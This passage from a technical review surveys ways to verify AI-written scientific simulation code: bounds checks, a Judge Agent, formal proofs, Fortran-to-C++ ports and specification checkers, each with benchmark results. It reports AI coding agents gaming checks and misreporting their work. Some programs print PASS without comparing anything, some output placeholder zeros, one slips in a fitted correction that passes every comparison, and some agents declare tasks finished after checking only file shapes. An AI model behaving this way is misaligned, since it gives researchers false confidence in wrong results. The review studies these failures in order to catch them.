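| The heat leaving the left half equals the heat supplied there | Fails |

The fifth result is surprising, since the program has the wrong law for how heat flows. The source 1 + 4x supplies 3 units of heat in total, and in the faulty solution 0.84 units leave through the left end and 2.16 through the right, exactly 3 in total. The totals match because, when k rises at a steady rate, the missing term adds up to an amount proportional to the difference in temperature between the two ends, and both ends are at zero. Heat does not balance in the left half alone, which receives 1 unit but loses only about 0.75.

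A balance is therefore worth checking over parts of the system as well as the whole. Some programs also conserve energy by construction, because they calculate the flow across each boundary between cells once and use it for both neighbours. For those programs, a conservation check can show that flows are added and subtracted correctly, but it will not catch a wrong formula for the flow. An agent that relies only on general checks can therefore report that a wrong program passed them all.

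The constant-conductivity check is a limiting case, where the tester sets a parameter to a value that makes the problem easy. Limiting cases are quick and catch gross mistakes, but they switch off the terms that make the full problem hard, so it helps to note which terms each one leaves active.

### Bounds on one particular answer

Dovelos developed a stricter check that works on the researcher's actual problem. It comes from work on a heart treatment in which a metal electrode destroys tissue with electric pulses. The output is the electrical impedance between the electrode and a grounded boundary, and its true value is 93.95 ohms.

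The check puts a lower and an upper bound on the true impedance. Any voltage field with the right values on the electrode and the ground gives an impedance no higher than the true one, and any current that conserves charge exactly gives one no lower. The solver supplies the voltage field, and another program computes the current if the solver does not. A small independent checker then compares the boundary values with a written specification and calculates the two bounds, including the effect of rounding. This works without knowing the true answer or assuming that the solver is correct.

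To test it, Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver and ran each version on three grids:

| Bug | Impedance (true value 93.95 ohms) | How the checker caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Boundary values break the specification |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode switched on | 390.9 | Boundary values break the specification |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | Impedance outside the bounds |
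| Weighting for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | Impedance outside the bounds |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Impedance outside the bounds |

All five versions converged, so they all passed a grid refinement study. An engineer who knew only roughly how large the answer should be would have caught just the version that gave 0.393. The insulated boundary is the hardest case to catch because its result is off by only 0.2 percent.

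The correct solver was also AI-written, an 88-line program by Claude Opus 5.5. Dovelos asked a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8, for two more programs, and both were wrong. One crashed but returned the exit code for success. The other set the boundary values but never used them in the equations, so the voltage dropped to zero one grid cell away from the electrode. Its impedance was more than a million times too low, yet it converged smoothly over the three grids. The checker's bounds were too wide to support its answer. Dovelos notes that a manufactured solution would have caught this error too. Three programs are far too few to give an error rate, and the planted bugs were chosen by hand, so the experiment shows which errors refinement can miss but not how often it misses them.

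Dovelos tested the method only on a steady, linear problem with circular symmetry, and the theory behind the bounds does not apply to every equation. The bounds are useful only when the solver's answer is already quite accurate. They hold for the equations in the specification, even if those equations do not describe the heart correctly.

### Automating the checks: the Judge Agent

Most people who ask an AI assistant for a simulation are not numerical analysts and are unlikely to run any of these checks. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, had AI agents run the checks instead. Yang is the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI C Corp, which develops the system.

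Three agents divide the work. The Plan Agent turns a request in plain language into a structured specification that includes a tolerance. Before any code runs, the Judge Agent checks that the units agree, that the boundary and initial conditions are compatible, that the problem has a single stable solution, that the chosen method converges, and that the calculation is feasible with the available computing resources. If a check fails, it sends the plan back for up to three redesigns or rejects the problem. The Execute Agent then writes and runs the solver, and the Judge Agent audits the result for conservation, symmetry and physically possible values.

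In one combustion problem, for example, some reactions ran far faster than others, and the Judge Agent rejected a simple time-stepping method that could not handle them. In a medical imaging test without the Judge Agent, the program used a scanner rotation of 360 degrees instead of 180. The image had doubled edges and more than 5,000 impossible negative values.

Yang counted silent failures, meaning answers that looked fine but missed the tolerance when compared with an expert's result:

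| Checks in use | Silent failures in 134 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Checks before running only | 8 (6%) |
| Checks before and after running | 2 (1.5%) |

Of the 134 cases, 12 are problems that Yang used to design the checks, so success on those means little. Another 50 are inputs built to break the system, which makes it hard to treat the 42 percent as an ordinary failure rate.

The other 72 problems are the best evidence. Twelve scientists from 12 institutions, none with ties to the company, each submitted six problems they had already solved in their own research. A coordinator from outside the company collected the problems before anything ran, and Yang had fixed the criteria for success in advance. The full system solved 64 of the 72 (89 percent), compared with 53 percent without the Judge Agent. On the hardest group, it solved 79 percent with the Judge Agent and 29 percent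 without it. Of the eight problems the full system did not solve, only one ended in a wrong answer. Two ran out of memory, and the system rejected the other five, three of them correctly because the problem had no well-defined solution.

The improvement is large and comes from textbook mathematics. Yang did not compare the Judge Agent with a human analyst running the same checks, but estimates that a person would need two to four hours per problem to run them.

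The system excludes some problems by design. Yang requires that a problem can be written down completely, that it has one solution which changes only gradually when the inputs do, that some method converges to that solution, and that the error can be bounded. Problems near a tipping point fail the last condition. For example, a column under a growing load eventually buckles to one side or the other, and near the buckling load a tiny change in the inputs decides which. Both remaining silent failures occurred near tipping points, one in buckling and one in a flow close to the speed at which its pattern changes. The Judge Agent cannot yet detect such points. Yang has proposed ways to do so but has not built them.

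The larger weakness is the specification, since a language model writes it. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the Plan Agent wrote the wrong equations for four. Yang's paper reports in one place that the Judge Agent caught all four, and in another that it caught three-quarters of them. The error bounds hold only if the specification is right. If the Plan Agent mistakenly wrote −k u″ = f for the heated rod, the units would still agree, the solution would be unique and stable, the scheme would converge, and the total heat would balance.

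### What a proof can certify

Unlike tests, a mathematical proof can cover every input. In 2004 Roy thought a formal proof of a simulation code's correctness was "probably not forthcoming", but researchers have since proved parts of such codes correct with proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) that check every step of a proof.

In *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion*, Appel (2025) proved that a short C program correctly repacks a matrix of mostly zeros into the compact form that many solvers use. "I have never run this program, I have only proved it correct," Appel writes. The input can list several values for the same position in the matrix, which the program must add together, and in computer arithmetic the rounded total depends on the order of addition. The obvious specification was therefore wrong, because no single output is the correct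 one. Appel's specification accepts the result of adding the values in any order, and leaves the size of the rounding error to a separate proof.

Whole solvers are harder to check. *Shock with Confidence* (Gorard and Hakim, 2025) presents a tool that generates C code for equations of waves and shocks, along with proofs about the method behind the code. The proofs cover whether errors stay under control, whether the program conserves quantities such as momentum, and whether it settles on a physically possible solution. These properties matter most around shock waves, where manufactured solutions are weakest. The proofs are complete for three systems of equations, including a version of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, but only partial for a gas at constant temperature. They do not give the size of the error in a particular run. They also do not cover the code for building grids, running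 in parallel and handling data in any larger simulation package that uses the solver.

Much of the work in 2026 went into foundations. Fountoulakis and colleagues, who audited the competition for fast matrix code, used AI agents to build a library of 1.7 million lines of Lean that includes proved limits on rounding error for many standard matrix algorithms. But the limits assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to store, and the library does not yet connect them to the compiled code that people run. *FloatLib* (2026) narrows part of that gap by defining computer arithmetic precisely in Lean, with proofs that link fast routines to the definition.

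*LeanBET* (2026) avoids the gap by writing the program in Lean itself, so the code and the proof are in the same language. The program calculates the surface area of materials from measurements of how much gas they adsorb, a much smaller task than a simulation. For the finite element method, *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) so far proves only properties of the elements, as a step towards proving the programs that use them. Mohit Tekriwal leads a project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that aims to prove properties of programs in a common form into which compilers translate many languages, so that nobody has to rewrite each program by hand for a proof assistant.

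None of this removes the need for a correct specification. A proof assistant would accept a proof that the faulty rod program solves −k u″ = f to within its discretisation and rounding errors, because that claim is true. Someone still has to notice that this equation does not apply to a rod with varying conductivity.

Appel argues that a reader can leave the proof to the machine and must inspect only the statement of the theorem and every definition it depends on, which comes to 39 lines for the matrix program. Fountoulakis and colleagues have AI agents do this reading for their library. Some agents compare each formal statement with the textbook passage it came from. In the more thorough reviews, one agent translates the statement back into ordinary prose without seeing the source, and another compares the translation with the source. Fountoulakis and colleagues warn that these reviews are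 judgements, not proofs, and that separate reviewers can still make the same mistake.

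## Checking against an existing program

Many simulations have no exact solution, but often an older, established program already does the same job. In code-to-code comparison, a tester runs the new program and the established one, called the reference program, on the same inputs and measures how far their outputs differ.

This check is well suited to rewriting old scientific code in a new language, a job that AI agents now do. Many climate, plasma and chemistry models are in Fortran, which dates from the 1950s, and the groups that run them want versions that work well on graphics processors (GPUs). Two 2026 papers describe such comparisons in detail. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026), Claude translated FESOM2, a model of the ocean and its sea ice, from about 74,000 lines of Fortran to C and then to C++. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific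 Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026), Claude translated the atmosphere model NICAM directly from Fortran to C++, reducing about 140,000 lines to 35,000.

### Comparing along the way

Comparing only the final outputs shows that something is wrong but not where. Each time step of the ocean model has about 17 stages, so Koldunov's team had both programs save a few variables after every stage. A short script then found the first stage at which the saved values differed.

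A correct routine also gives a wrong answer if an earlier routine passes it a wrong input. To tell whether a C++ routine was itself wrong or had received a wrong input, Ren's team saved the inputs and outputs of each Fortran routine to files, ran the C++ version on the saved inputs and compared its outputs with the saved ones.

This method tests a routine well but misses mistakes in whatever produces its inputs. In NICAM, the physics routines had all passed their tests, but a run of the whole model showed the wrong amount of heat radiation reaching the ground. The tests had read the surface temperature from the saved files, whereas the full model has to calculate it at start-up, and the new program lacked that step. Ren's team therefore also ran the whole model for 30 or 60 time steps after adding each new component and compared its fields, energy and mass with those of the Fortran version.

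When Koldunov's team moved their model from C to C++, they kept the old version of each routine in the new program. When a switch is on, the model runs both versions on the same live data, records the largest difference and continues with the new result. The switch can stay on for a whole production run, so the comparison covers every state the model passes through, not just a few saved ones.

### How close is close enough

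Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit. Computers normally keep about 16 significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. Different compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions, may choose different orders. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and it may multiply and add with one rounding instead of two. The differences are usually tiny, but subtracting nearly equal numbers can magnify them. For example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

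The right tolerance depends on what changed between the two programs. If the compiler and the order of operations stay the same, the tolerance can be zero. The C++ ocean model matched the C version byte for byte on ordinary processors over a simulated year of 17,280 time steps.

A new language usually requires a new compiler, which can change rounding, so Ren and colleagues allowed each routine a relative difference of 10⁻¹³, hundreds of times the rounding error of a single operation. They also accepted any absolute difference below 10⁻¹², because a harmless difference in a value near zero can be a large fraction of that value. Some intermediate quantities amplify rounding errors enough to exceed both limits. The team documented these exceptions and still applied the limits to the calculations that used those quantities.

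Koldunov and colleagues measured how much rounding alone made the GPU version differ from the ordinary one, which was about 10⁻³ per step in temperature and 10⁻⁴ in velocity. They used these measurements to set a separate limit on the difference for each variable. Real bugs typically produced differences about a thousand times larger, so they were easy to distinguish from rounding.

Strict limits on numerical differences are worth using where possible. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes converting part of the quantum chemistry program GAMESS from an old form of Fortran to a newer one. The project accepted only exact numerical reproduction, on the grounds that a plausible wrong answer can pass a test suite but cannot match an energy to twelve digits.

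Such limits make no sense when the new program uses a different method or grid. For example, the correct program for the cooling rod gives answers almost half a degree apart on its coarse and fine grids. One way to choose a better limit is to change the reference program's settings and see how far its answer moves. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) did this with CLASS-PT, an established program that predicts how galaxies cluster, by halving the number of frequencies in its integrals.

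The same comparison shows that a reference program's results depend on its developers' choices as well as on the physics. The new code agreed better with CLASS-PT once it used some of the same approximations, such as the method for separating the smooth part of the galaxy signal from the ripples on top, so the earlier gap was partly a difference between two defensible methods. A tester who assumed that CLASS-PT was correct would have looked for a bug in the new code.

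| What changed | Example | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Programming framework only | FESOM2, C to C++ | Zero |
| Language and compiler, one routine at a time | NICAM, Fortran to C++ | 10⁻¹³ relative or 10⁻¹² absolute |
| Processor | FESOM2 on a GPU | A measured ceiling for each variable |
| The whole program, written anew | Claude's cosmology solver | 0.1 percent (the target) |

### Models in which small differences grow

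Climate modellers check a translated program by testing whether its results fall within the range that the old program produces across its own runs. Comparing single values, such as the temperature over Paris on day 30, would not show whether the translation is correct, because the atmosphere is chaotic and a difference in the last digit grows until two runs of the same model have different weather.

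*HECT* (2020) describes how this works for CESM, an American climate model. Scientists run the model many times on a trusted machine, starting each run from slightly different conditions. The spread of this ensemble shows how much the results vary naturally, and scientists judge new runs against it. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that they used such a test when the model moved from the supercomputer Yellowstone to its successor, Cheyenne.

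Ren and colleagues ran the Fortran and C++ versions of NICAM 100 times each. They changed the starting temperatures at random by at most a ten-billionth of a degree, and used the same 100 starting states for both versions. Each run covered ten simulated days. From the second half of each run they calculated 59 quantities, including energy budgets and global averages, and scored each one as

z = (x − m) / s

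where x is the value from one run, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. A z of 2 means that the value is two standard deviations from the Fortran average. In both versions, 95.3 percent of the 5,900 scores lay between −2 and 2, and the typical run had two quantities outside that range. Some outliers are expected, since a bell-shaped distribution puts about 5 percent of its values there.

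The overall percentage is a weak test by itself. If a bug pushed one of the 59 quantities outside the range in every run, the percentage would fall by less than two points. Ren's team therefore compared the distributions for each quantity separately and found that they overlapped substantially. The team did not use the CESM test's formal pass-or-fail rule, so people have to judge whether the overlap is sufficient.

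Koldunov and colleagues compared a single five-year run of the C ocean model with a Fortran run. The five-year average surface temperatures differed by just 0.006 °C, but the correlation for sea-ice velocity was only about 0.92. Without an ensemble of Fortran runs to show how much the ice motion varies naturally, it is hard to tell whether chaos or a small mistake explains the differences in ice velocity.

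A failed ensemble test also doesn't show what caused the failure. *HECT* warns that tests which discard information about the runs are more likely to miss changes that alter the simulated climate. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) points out that the method suits changes that should not affect the scientific conclusions, such as a new compiler. When scientists add a new physical process, they expect the results to change, so the old ensemble is no longer the right standard.

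### A cosmology solver tested against CLASS

Mishra-Sharma had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new solver, not a line-by-line translation of the reference program, CLASS. CLASS is written in C. The new solver uses JAX, a Python library that makes it differentiable, meaning it can also calculate how its output changes with each input. This makes fitting a cosmological model to data much faster.

Mishra-Sharma wrote the goals into a file that the agent consulted throughout. The new program was to have all the features of CLASS and match its main scientific outputs to 0.1 percent. He chose that figure because CLASS and CAMB, the two standard programs for this calculation, typically agree to about that level. The agent also logged its attempts, including failed ones, so that later sessions would not repeat those. It used CLASS to build tests and ran them continuously as it worked. A small error early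 in the calculation shifts everything after it, so a reference program is especially useful for tracing a discrepancy to its source.

The post reports agreement to within one percent, short of the 0.1 percent target, and Mishra-Sharma calls the result "not production-grade". The record of how the accuracy improved also comes from the agent, which reconstructed it at his request.

For a time, the agent tested its code at only one parameter setting. This was risky because a program with the diffusivity of aluminium hard-coded would pass any number of tests on aluminium rods but fail on copper ones. The agent also had trouble with gauge conventions, which are different but equivalent ways of describing small ripples in the early universe. Two programs that use different gauges can agree on everything observable while their intermediate numbers differ. The agent spent hours on some bugs that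 a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

Agreement with CLASS is good evidence that the agent reproduced CLASS, but weaker evidence about the physics, because the agent had the CLASS source code. CLASS and CAMB are separate programs, so agreement between them is stronger evidence about the physics.

An earlier experiment shows how much a comparison can reveal that other checks miss. Mudur, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-driven framework for cosmological model-building and exploration*, had Claude Sonnet 4 add a theory of dark energy to CLASS, then compared the result with an existing implementation. They tried this once with a detailed description that included numerical tips, and once with only the research paper:

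| What the agent received | Largest error in dark energy | Largest error in the clustering of matter |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 0.00002% | 0.01% |
| Research paper only | 25% | 10% |

Both versions ran and fitted the astronomical observations equally well, so only the comparison exposed the difference between them. It arose partly because the agent had left out a change to the numerical integration. Even with the detailed description, errors reached 12 percent for a more complicated theory.

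Sometimes no existing program is available to compare with. In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude write a solver for small distortions in the spectrum of the Big Bang's afterglow, a calculation for which no complete open-source program existed. They checked it against simplified formulas, published spectra and tables that an established but closed program had produced. Physicists still found errors, including wrong factors in the equations, that more than 950 automated tests had missed.

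### How a change of language changes the meaning

In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post by the computer security firm Trail of Bits, three leading models translated a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote n + 1. The largest value a standard C integer can hold is usually 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that value is undefined in C, and on many machines the result wraps around to a large negative number, while Python returns 2,147,483,648. The Python answer is usually better, but some random-number generators rely on wrapping around, and a literal Python translation of one would produce different numbers without any error message.

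Array order causes similar trouble. Fortran stores a table column by column, and C stores it row by row. Take this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Fortran stores a table with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 in memory as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. A C program that reads the same memory by rows gets 1, 4, 2 in the first row and 5, 3, 6 in the second. The program doesn't crash, because the number of values is right. A test with a symmetric table, which is common in physics, misses the mistake because both readings are identical.

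Array indices usually start at one in Fortran and at zero in C, and Fortran programmers can choose any starting index. *ORB5X* (2026), which describes using language models to help move a plasma simulation from Fortran to C++, lists indexing as the most common problem. Comparing results with a reference is a good way to find such errors. In CLAX-PT, a later cosmology project that Nguyen (2026) describes in *Physics Is All You Need?*, the agent fixed an array-order mistake this way, but it also slipped in a fitted correction that passed every comparison.

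Differences in rounding are harder to catch. Fortran's ANINT function rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python equivalent, NumPy's round, takes halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The two agree on 2.25 and even on 1.5, so a test must include a value such as 2.5 to tell them apart. In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two Claude models to translate 50 snippets containing ANINT or a close relative, six times each. On average, Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and the newer Opus 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used program for simulating materials, the wrong rounding changes all three components of an electric dipole from −4 to 4.

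Koldunov and colleagues found that the assistant also changed the code's meaning deliberately, to "improve" it. An earlier attempt to translate the ocean model had failed because small simplifications accumulated, each with plausible results. For the second attempt, they required a line-by-line translation and allowed only mechanical changes, such as a different starting index. They could then treat any difference from the Fortran as a bug in the new program, without debating whether it might be better physics.

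### Translations that only looked correct

*More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows what happens when nobody compares the outputs directly. Three open-source models translated 30 small scientific and computing programs among CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of programming parallel processors, using two automated systems, the paper's own and an older one. Of the translated programs, 999 produced output.

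Both systems ran each program, and a translation passed if the program exited normally and did not print a word such as FAIL. This depends on the translated program to report its own mistakes. About 700 of the 999 passed. A stricter check, which the researchers applied afterwards, rejected 117 of those, or one in six:

| Reason for rejection | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real calculation | 31 | The program fills its output with zeros |
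| Numerical error | 28 | Colour values in an image are off by up to 255 |
| Skipped verification | 25 | The program prints PASS without comparing anything |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code always uses 0.3, but the test asked for 0.001 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The code ignores one dimension of the data |
| Random-number error | 4 | Each thread gets a seed, instead of each element |
| Main calculation never ran | 2 | The reported running time is not a number |
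| Other | 6 | |

In the stricter check, DeepSeek V4 Flash read the original program and the translation's output and judged whether the translation was good. The same model had written about a third of the translations. It did not obviously favour its own work, since 61 of the 117 rejected programs were its own, but a model can miss the same mistake both when writing a program and when checking it. Its instructions also told it to reject output that it could not verify, so some of the 25 programs that skipped verification may have calculated the right answer. The 117 is therefore an estimate rather than a count of proven errors, although a program that prints only zeros is almost certainly wrong.

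Even a real comparison can miss errors if the inputs are poorly chosen. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, examined a translated simulation of nerve cells. After a cell fires, it must rest briefly before it can fire again, and the translation had lost the line that counts down the rest period. The original and the translation still gave identical outputs on three sets of inputs from the program's developers, each covering only 10 or 50 time steps. *Kaizen* exposed the error by generating many varied inputs and running both programs on each. The experiment used specialised models, not the leading general ones, so its error rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the need for varied inputs applies to any translation.

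### What a comparison cannot find

A comparison cannot find a mistake that both programs share. If the Fortran ocean model contained a wrong formula, the line-by-line rule would require the C version to contain it too, and a correct version would fail the test.

The two programs can also agree because neither has calculated the values being compared. Koldunov and colleagues describe fields that the new model set up but never calculated, so they stayed at zero. The Fortran model left the same fields empty at that stage of the run, so the comparison passed. The mistake appeared only when a later part of the model needed the values. They addressed this with a simple range check that flags any field whose value is physically impossible.

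Some mistakes only show up in long runs. The bug that took them the most effort was in a constant in the time-stepping method, which should have been 0.1 but was 0.000000001 in the new model. Short tests passed because they used a small time step, at which the error had a negligible effect. With the longer production step, the simulation became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days. A comment in the code stated the wrong value, which delayed the discovery by several sessions. The team now tests for one to two simulated years with production settings, and requires the assistant to quote the exact line of Fortran for every constant. The ten-day ensemble that Ren and colleagues used would probably have missed a bug like this one.

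Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tests use a limited set of saved inputs and do not systematically cover boundary cases. Their program does refuse to run with options they have not translated, which is safer than running untested code.

Dai and colleagues turned each translation decision into a fixed rule, such as the correct replacement for ANINT, and their tool applies that rule everywhere. They used Lean to prove that 121 of these rules preserve the meaning of the Fortran, some only under stated conditions. The proofs cover every input that meets those conditions, including halves that testers didn't think to try.

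## Code that runs but solves the wrong problem

A substance spreads through a flat plate with a round hole in it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, use this problem as their first example. The intended equation is

∂c/∂t − ∇·(D∇c) = s

where c is the concentration, D is the diffusivity, which varies across the plate, and s is the rate at which a source adds or removes the substance. The edge of the hole is sealed, and the concentration starts from a given pattern. The researchers then prepared five inputs, each with one change:

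| Change | What the program simulates instead |
|---|---|
| The edge of the hole absorbs the substance | A plate that leaks at the hole |
| The source is missing | A plate to which nothing adds the substance |
| The diffusivity is the same everywhere | A plate made of a single material |
| The problem is steady instead of transient | Only the final state, with no history |
| The initial condition is wrong | The right plate with the wrong starting pattern |

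All five converge without an error message. These are specification errors, in which a program correctly solves a problem the researcher did not ask for. Grid refinement cannot reveal them. Comparing the results with those of a reference program would, but a researcher who asks for a new simulation often has only a description in words.

### Reading the equation back from the code

In most programs the equation is hard to see because it is spread over loops and arrays. Song's team worked with MOOSE, an open-source finite element framework in which the user lists the parts of the problem by name in an input file. The basic part is a kernel, which MOOSE's *Kernels System* documentation defines as "a piece of physics". Each kernel represents one or more terms of the equation, and MOOSE adds them up.

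For example, take fluid that seeps through porous rock. The equation is −∇·((K/μ)∇p) = 0, where p is the pressure, K measures how easily the rock lets fluid through, and μ is the fluid's viscosity. The main entries of the input file are:

| Part of the file | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | DarcyFluxPressure | The flow term, which is the only term |
| Boundary conditions | Left side, 1,000,000 | The pressure there is a million pascals |
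| Boundary conditions | Right side, 0 | The pressure there is zero |
| Materials | Conductivity, 10⁻⁹ | The value of K/μ |

The file has no entries for the top and bottom of the rock. In the finite element method, a boundary with no entry is sealed to fluid, so MOOSE runs the file without them. That is correct here, but if an assistant omits the entry for an open boundary, MOOSE seals that boundary too, without a warning. Likewise, if an assistant omits the time-derivative kernel from a time-dependent problem, the file describes a valid steady problem.

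Because the entries have fixed meanings, a program can turn the file back into an equation. The checker that Song and colleagues built looks up each kernel in a table that gives the corresponding term. It also collects the coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, the domain size, the start and end times, and whether the problem is steady or transient. It then compares this list, item by item, with a list for the intended problem. It does not run the simulation or use a language model to judge the file.

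Each comparison has one of three results. If the intended conductivity of the rock is 10⁻⁹, the check is satisfied when the file also gives 10⁻⁹ and violated when it gives 10⁻⁸. The check is unresolved when the value comes from something the checker can't evaluate, or when a kernel is missing from the table. Without this third result, the checker would have to either accept code it couldn't evaluate or reject code that might be right.

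To test the checker, the researchers rewrote the expert input files in ways that preserve the physics, and it accepted all 962 rewrites. They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics. The checker flagged 1,286 of these, left 27 unresolved and accepted none. A researcher can therefore trust an acceptance for the kinds of change tested.

The method suits only software in which each language construct corresponds to a term of the equation, such as FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, three other tools for solving such equations. Song and colleagues consider OpenFOAM, the widely used flow solver, a poor fit because its files do not lay out the equation this way. The method would be even harder to apply to an ordinary Python or C++ solver, such as the rod program.

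### Results on 220 requests

MooseBench, Song and colleagues' benchmark, contains 220 simulation requests, each with an expert's input file as the reference. Almost half are about heat conduction, and the rest cover flow in porous rock, the deformation of solids, and changes in the internal structure of materials. The requests describe the physics without using MOOSE's terminology. For example, one request is to simulate a substance spreading for two seconds through a square with zero concentration on the left, a constant inflow on the right, and insulation at the top and bottom.

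An input counted as running if it passed a two-second test in MOOSE, and as violating the reference if at least one check was violated:

| Inputs | Share that violate the reference |
|---|---|
| Three models, one attempt per request, inputs that run | 41–60% |
| The same models, inputs that run to completion | 39–56% |
| GPT-6 Sol, inputs that run | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, inputs that run | 30% |

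The last two rows are not directly comparable with the first two, because the newer models there wrote out a specification before writing the code. GPT-6 Sol did poorly even with this extra step. The difference between it and GPT-6.1 Terra suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model, and that a newer model is not necessarily better.

To test whether violated checks affected the answer, the researchers solved a subset of 98 cases and compared the outputs with the reference solutions. Of the 63 outputs with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1 percent, compared with six of the 48 that satisfied every check. Some of those six may differ from the reference in ways that the checker does not assess, such as mesh quality.

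The first version of the paper, from May 2026, breaks down the mistakes of three models by the part of the problem they affected. One input can appear in several rows:

| Part that differed from the reference | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary conditions | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Coefficients | 35% | 45% | 37% |
| Missing or extra terms | 35% | 25% | 40% |
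| Steady or transient | 10% | 8% | 19% |
| Initial conditions | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These percentages are rough, because the researchers later corrected some references and revised the checker, but boundary conditions are by far the largest category for all three models. In one example, the request was for cooling by convection, in which a surface loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. The generated input instead fixed the surface at the surrounding temperature, which made the temperature near that boundary wrong by about 80 degrees. In another, one substance was supposed to decay and produce a second, but the input left out the term that connects them, so the two evolved independently.

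### How far to trust the percentages

Each of the three models in the main test had one attempt and could not run its code and revise it. The researchers also switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers, for the models they reached through a company's programming interface. Researchers normally leave reasoning on when they use these models. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often a careful user of the same models would get code that solves the wrong problem, but the experiment can't show by how much.

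The comparison is also literal, so it can flag a valid choice as a violation when the request leaves that choice open. One request asks for the steady concentration across a thin membrane with uniform diffusivity but doesn't specify the diffusivity. The solution is a straight line whatever the diffusivity is, so an input with 0.001 is as good as one with 1, although the coefficients differ. Seven of the 63 violating outputs in the solved subset were within 1 percent of the reference, and such differences may explain some of them.

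The references contained errors too. In 34 of the 220, the researchers found a total of 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign. The mistake is easy to make in MOOSE, which moves every term to the left side of the equation. Decay at a rate λ becomes

∂u/∂t + λu = 0

so a positive number means that the substance disappears. The kernel called Reaction follows this rule. According to MOOSE, though, the similarly named MatReaction adds −L·v, so a positive L makes the substance grow. Someone who swaps one kernel for the other and keeps the number turns decay into production, and the program still runs.

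The checker could not have caught these mistakes by itself, because it derived the intended specification from the reference files. Song and colleagues found them by going back to the original requests, and the December 2026 version of the paper uses the corrected references. The mistakes are a reason to treat small differences between models with caution, but they do not undermine the main result. Nobody asked people to write the same 220 inputs, so the percentages do not show whether people would do better.

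### Other tests of finished runs

In other benchmarks, many runs also finish with unusable results, although not all of these benchmarks isolate specification errors. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, gave an AI agent 30 tasks about wind around buildings. Each task was scored out of 100, with up to 60 points for complete files and records and the rest for numbers that an independent program could recompute from the raw output and match with a reference. The agent earned at least 60 points on 28 tasks but got credit for its numbers on only six.

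Some of these failures are in bookkeeping. An agent may leave out the sampling times or deliver a file from an earlier run, so nobody can recompute its result. Others change the problem. To study how rough ground affects the wind, for example, an agent should change the roughness and keep the wind speed, mesh and turbulence model fixed. If it also changes one of those, each simulation may be fine, but comparing them doesn't show the effect of roughness. Qu and colleagues wrote a program that turns a task's requirements into checks that run while the agent works. With the same model and budget, the number of tasks that earned credit for their numerical results rose from six to 17, but the other 13 still earned none.

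*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) scores the same agents on FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM tasks, using both a language model's judgement of whether the run succeeded and a strict numerical check of the flow. In some configurations, the two scores differed by about 20 percentage points. The same model's success rate also changed by 15.5 points depending on whether it had the appropriate tutorial. A tutorial helps with syntax, but an agent can keep tutorial settings that don't fit the new problem. *OSWorld-Science* reports two runs in which the agent kept a tutorial's tolerances.

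The faults can be small. In one group of 20 failed runs in that benchmark, eight needed only one changed word or line to pass. In 18 runs, the agent missed a wrong setting or a loss of data when it exported the results, and reported that it had finished. It had checked only row counts and the shape of the files.

### Repairing the code against a specification

Song and colleagues tested whether an AI model can fix code using a checker's list of the differences between the code and its specification. They found that it depends on who wrote the specification.

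The model first turned the request into a specification and wrote an input file from it. It then had one chance to repair the file, using its own review in one version of the experiment and the checker's report on where the file departed from the specification in the other. The researchers kept every repaired file, even if the repair had made it worse, and scored each from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with the expert reference. Serious mistakes, such as a missing time derivative, counted for more.

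With the model's own specification, the report did worse than self-review for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. It did better for GPT-6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-32B, and made no clear difference for two others.

The harm can arise when the model misreads the request. Suppose a researcher asks for a rod with one insulated end, but the model's specification fixes that end at 0 °C. If the code correctly insulates the end, the checker reports a violation, and the model replaces the correct line with a wrong one.

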